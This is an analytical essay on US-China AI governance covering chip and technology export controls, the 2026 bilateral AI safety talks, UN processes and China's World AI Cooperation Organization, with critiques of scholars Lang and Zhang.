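Since 2022, the United States has tightened its chip export controls and then loosened some of them. The tightening came in October 2023. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications for chips of that class case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Controls on the most advanced chips remained. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but notes that Chinese companies are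 finding ways around them.

China has built up its own export controls, sometimes in direct response to American ones. According to Cui, in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the United States extended its restrictions on 29 September 2025 to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Some of these applied even to goods that foreign factories made with Chinese materials or technology, in terms much like those of American law, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year, which suggests that each valued them partly for bargaining. In August 2026 China tightened controls on drone parts and technology bound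 for the United States, as the law firm CMS reported in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*.

The Chinese measure closest to Lang's subject is a draft that two ministries published on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with stacked components.

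The draft would leave most AI technology free to export, and it exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, mentioning AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. This differs from the American chip rules, which single out China. Still, Beijing evidently saw some urgency, since companies had to start registering certain technology transfers the day the draft appeared, a month before public consultation closed.

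The draft weakens China's position as a critic of export controls, since Beijing has opposed unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains. It also makes Lang and Zhang's description of Western strategy fit China fairly well, because Chinese companies are trying to win users abroad with cheap models while their government keeps the most sensitive know-how at home.

Like the American proposal to rent out chips, the draft treats use and transfer differently. AsiaOne reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but that the controls would cover placing a model abroad if it contained restricted technology. A ministry or hospital outside China that wanted to run such a model on its own machines, to keep its data in the country, might first need the Chinese government's approval.

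## Can the two countries agree on rules for AI, and what should China do?

Countries can use national controls to restrict who may obtain a technology, but they need to agree on how developers should test it and what two governments should do if an AI system causes serious damage across a border. In the 2025 essay, Lang gives three reasons why agreement will be difficult.

### Three obstacles to global rules

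The first is that the technology is still changing. Lang writes that AI is early in its life cycle and that governments keep revising their regulations, increasingly to loosen them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that the EU had begun to relax its rules to encourage innovation, and Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could destroy a young industry. Governments are unlikely to want more international rules while they are trying to reduce their own.

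*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) describes the same trend a year later. The United States and Britain had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the summits in Paris and India had moved away from safety towards innovation and investment. But countries with looser rules at home can still agree on some things. A government can leave its own companies alone and still want a warning when another country's system gets out of control, which was roughly the Trump administration's position in 2026.

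The second obstacle Lang identifies is rivalry between the great powers. The main American example is Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI over four years, which President Trump announced in January 2025. Lang describes it as Trump's promise to invest, although the money was to come from companies such as SoftBank and OpenAI. DeepSeek's success, which Western newspapers compared to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, then raised tensions further. Lang thinks unified rules become less likely as more powers join the race.

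This account is rather one-sided. Lang treats American and European spending as a cause of rivalry, but presents China mostly as a country whose success alarmed others. Lang does not mention China's third state fund for the chip industry, which started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan.

The third obstacle is that governments put national security first, which can lead to the security dilemma that Wang Ziyuan sees as a cause of decoupling. An AI system that finds weaknesses in its owner's networks could also find them in a rival's, so the rival builds one too. Both governments are then less willing to accept a limit that the other might secretly ignore.

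Lang writes that policymakers should seek an advantage without creating such a dilemma, but that competitiveness and deterrence often come first. Lang calls the war in Ukraine a laboratory for AI in drones, intelligence, cyber operations and decision support. The dilemma will probably outlast the other two obstacles, since it can arise even when neither government intends harm.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

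Lang also claims that AI's threat to national security may exceed that of nuclear weapons, because AI is easy to use and can spread quickly. The argument is about access more than destructive power. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large industry, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them. Similarly, according to a RAND report in Lang and Zhang's survey, biological and cyber weapons are becoming easier to develop, while nuclear weapons still depend on sophisticated industry.

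Easy access alone does not make the threat greater. A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people in a day, and no AI incident has come close to that. In another RAND study in the survey, Michael Vermeer and colleagues examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. They could not rule it out, but thought each route would take long enough for people to respond. A threat to national security can fall far short of extinction, so their study does not refute Lang.

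Comparing AI to nuclear weapons also affects what kind of rules to seek, because it suggests an inspection agency like the one that monitors nuclear material. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, whom Lang and Zhang also cite, reject that approach because it would raise false hopes of stopping AI models from spreading. They prefer bodies like those that set standards for aviation and telecommunications.

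Lang's reason for the comparison supports Horowitz and Kahn, since inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot find every copy of a program. The most advanced models are a partial exception. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said in an interview translated by Pekingnology (2026) that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop them. An agreement between the two countries on how to train and test such models could therefore achieve a good deal, even if nobody could control the copies.

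### Three parallel tracks

In their 2026 study, Lang and Zhang expect relations between China and the West on AI to develop along three tracks at once. Governments will tighten and refine their controls on advanced chips, cloud computing, frontier models and military uses. They will also compete for markets and standards in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, where whoever offers the most usable, affordable and adaptable systems will win. And they will keep up a limited safety dialogue on catastrophic risks, nuclear stability and model verification, which means checking a developer's claims about a model without having to trust the developer.

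All three tracks already existed when the study came out in June 2026. The United States had introduced its chip controls in 2022 and its plan to export complete AI packages in 2025. Officials from both countries had met in Geneva for a dialogue on AI in May 2024, according to Sun (2026) in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

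The prediction is therefore that the arrangement will last and that trouble on one track won't halt another. That is uncertain, given that China suspended the joint cyber working group in 2014 over a single indictment.

### The safety talks of 2026

The talks so far mostly support the prediction. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. That claim covers only the trade consultations, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier meeting in Geneva.

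The American side proposed that each government notify the other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Bessent named non-state hackers and AI agents that escape control as dangers to both countries.

By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps important. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese announcement kept "AI".

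In November Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Without an agreed threshold, a government that wants to avoid embarrassment can decide an incident is not serious enough to report.

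Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The agreement covers much more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but is less precise. It could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only that an officer approves a long list that a computer drew up. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

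Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chip controls remained in dispute after Shenzhen. They did not stop the safety talks, but China has not fully accepted keeping the two issues separate. A China Daily editorial a week before the summit accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports, though it still supported the dialogue.

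Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives the United States a good reason to attend and China an equally good reason to say little.

This may be why the agenda has included alerts and testing methods but apparently not verification, which would require more openness. Sun doubts that the two militaries can be that open soon, and suggests building on principles they already share. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons, and then work through the steps of a nuclear decision to find where AI is too dangerous to use. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the next round cover a civilian subject, what developers must do before they release a system.

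### China's initiative and the AI summits

In a 2025 essay, Lang puts the United Nations, rather than talks between two countries, at the centre of AI governance. Lang traces the UN's work from UNESCO's 2021 ethics recommendation to plans for an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and presents the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as China's main contribution. The Initiative supports talks on a UN body for AI. It also calls for testing AI according to its level of risk, writing standards by broad consensus while respecting national differences, and helping developing countries catch up.

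Lang credits China with the UN General Assembly's July 2024 resolution on capacity building, which means helping countries gain the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern a technology. Lang also lists the March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, but does not mention that the United States led it. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. So two years ago each government could still get its own text through the UN without the other blocking it, at least if it was not binding.

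Another error is Lang's claim that China took part in the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris and signed the declaration of each. China signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Paris in February 2025, but it is not among the ten countries listed, along with the European Union, in the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. Nor is it among the twenty-seven countries behind the ministers' statement from the same summit.

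China did send a delegation to Seoul, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined voluntary safety commitments there, which may explain the confusion. The correction matters because Lang presents the signatures as evidence of China's "highly responsible" attitude. The United States did the opposite of China at two of the three summits, signing in Seoul and refusing to sign in Paris.

### How a "central role" became "an important role"

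The drafting of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital cooperation from September 2024, shows that the UN's leading role was less settled than Lang suggests. Xu Peixi, writing in the same journal issue as Lang and Zhang, traces one phrase about the UN's role in AI governance through the Compact's drafts.

| Draft | Date in 2024 | The UN's role |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | "central role" |
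| First draft | 15 May | "a vital role" |
| Second draft | 26 June | "a critical role" |
| Third draft to final text | July to September | "an important role" |

In July the third draft went through a silence procedure, under which a text passes if no country objects within 72 hours. Australia and others objected to the passages on data flows and AI. China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, then objected that the fourth draft had too much about human rights. The fifth draft dropped some of that language and won general agreement.

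Xu regards "an important role" as a compromise that leans towards the developing countries, because the United States had wanted the UN to have little or no role. That reading seems generous, since the wording became weaker in three successive drafts and was never strengthened again, even though the developing countries had enough power to force changes elsewhere in the text.

The Compact also applies only outside the military domain, so the important role it gives the UN does not cover the uses of AI that Lang thinks are most likely to prevent agreement.

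### American objections and Chinese replies

The Trump administration has since rejected UN leadership on AI. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. He defended the independence and sovereignty of nations, an argument that usually comes from China in debates about the internet. Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

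The American position has a reasonable case behind it. A body of 193 states moves slowly, and most of its members have never built an advanced model. Washington also distrusts China's motives, and complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. RAND researchers cited in Lang and Zhang's survey warn that AI projects with Chinese state funding could strengthen Beijing's influence over standards in the Global South.

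Chinese scholars reply that the alternative is worse. Yao's report warns against a closed system of rules that a few countries define, and finds that developing countries may remain suppliers of data and buyers of other countries' products. These countries have an interest in rules for AI whether or not they can build it. This is a good argument for giving them a vote, but it does not remove the suspicion that Beijing favours the UN partly because so many of its members vote with China.

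The UN process has continued without American enthusiasm. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss the preliminary findings of the forty-member scientific panel. Yao concludes that the UN is increasingly the main channel for AI governance. CSIS researchers whom Lang and Zhang cite were more cautious in October 2025 and saw the Dialogue mainly as a signal of political will. So far the UN process has produced talks and assessments but no binding limits on the countries that build the most powerful systems.

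Lang and Zhang also cite Carnegie researchers on the 2026 summit in India, where the United States fiercely opposed multilateral governance of AI. The researchers thought that the countries leading AI development had little reason to create a global body to oversee them. China is one of those countries, and it can support such a body much more easily while American opposition makes it unlikely to exist.

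### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the organisation in July 2025, and countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese newspaper IT Times, it is the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and plans to set up AI application centres with the regional blocs of Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa.

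Part of the need is clearly for AI that works in more languages. A Cambodian delegate told IT Times that leading models are trained mainly on Chinese and English text, and that Khmer lacks good standardised data. An Ethiopian delegate to the same Shanghai conference praised Chinese AI for supporting Amharic, which Xue Lan's interviewer said has more than 100 million users.

A separate organisation is somewhat at odds with China's support for a central UN role. Xue rejects the idea that it will replace the UN in some areas, arguing that the UN supplies legitimacy and the new organisation will turn ideas into practical work. This is convincing for training courses and language data, but less so for rules, because IT Times describes the organisation as a place where developing countries can help define standards, work that UN agencies and other international bodies already do.

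Membership will also limit what China's initiative can achieve. The interviewer said that twenty-nine countries had responded to it, most of them from the Global South. Standards set by such a group could spread through trade and aid but would not bind American developers.

### Lang's advice to China

In 2014, when China felt it had arrived late and had too little say, Lang wanted it to join every forum on rules for cyberspace and to clarify with Washington which acts were off limits. Lang also wanted China to speak for developing countries and build up its own technology.

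By 2026, Lang and Zhang were advising China as a country with something to export. They want it to develop its AI industry in an orderly way and to use digital cooperation under the Belt and Road, its programme of overseas infrastructure and investment, to share its experience of governing AI. They also say China should offer solutions to the Global South and make its regulations more compatible with other countries' rules. They recommend mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's tests or certificates instead of repeating them.

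In the 2014 advice, developing countries were governments for China to represent, but in the 2026 advice they are also places where Chinese systems and rules can take hold. Lang and Zhang say openly that one aim is to expand the global influence of China's "technology ecosystem and governance rules". The RAND researchers worry about much the same thing. Whether this influence is dangerous depends largely on whether the receiving countries can later switch suppliers and change the rules.

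The United States has become less prominent in the recommendations. The 2026 recommendations include taking a rational view of competition and cooperation with the United States, but no proposals for China to make in the safety talks. This is a weakness, because the study gives preventing loss of control and reducing miscalculation as reasons to keep talking. The 2014 advice to agree on clear limits would be more useful to a Chinese negotiator trying to decide what counts as a serious incident.

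Compatibility and mutual recognition are the most promising of the newer ideas, but also the most demanding, because other countries would have to trust Chinese laboratories and China would have to change some of its rules. Chinese regulations require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and few foreign regulators would want to certify that a service does so. Regulators in Jakarta or Brussels would be much more likely to accept a Chinese test of whether a medical system misreads scans.
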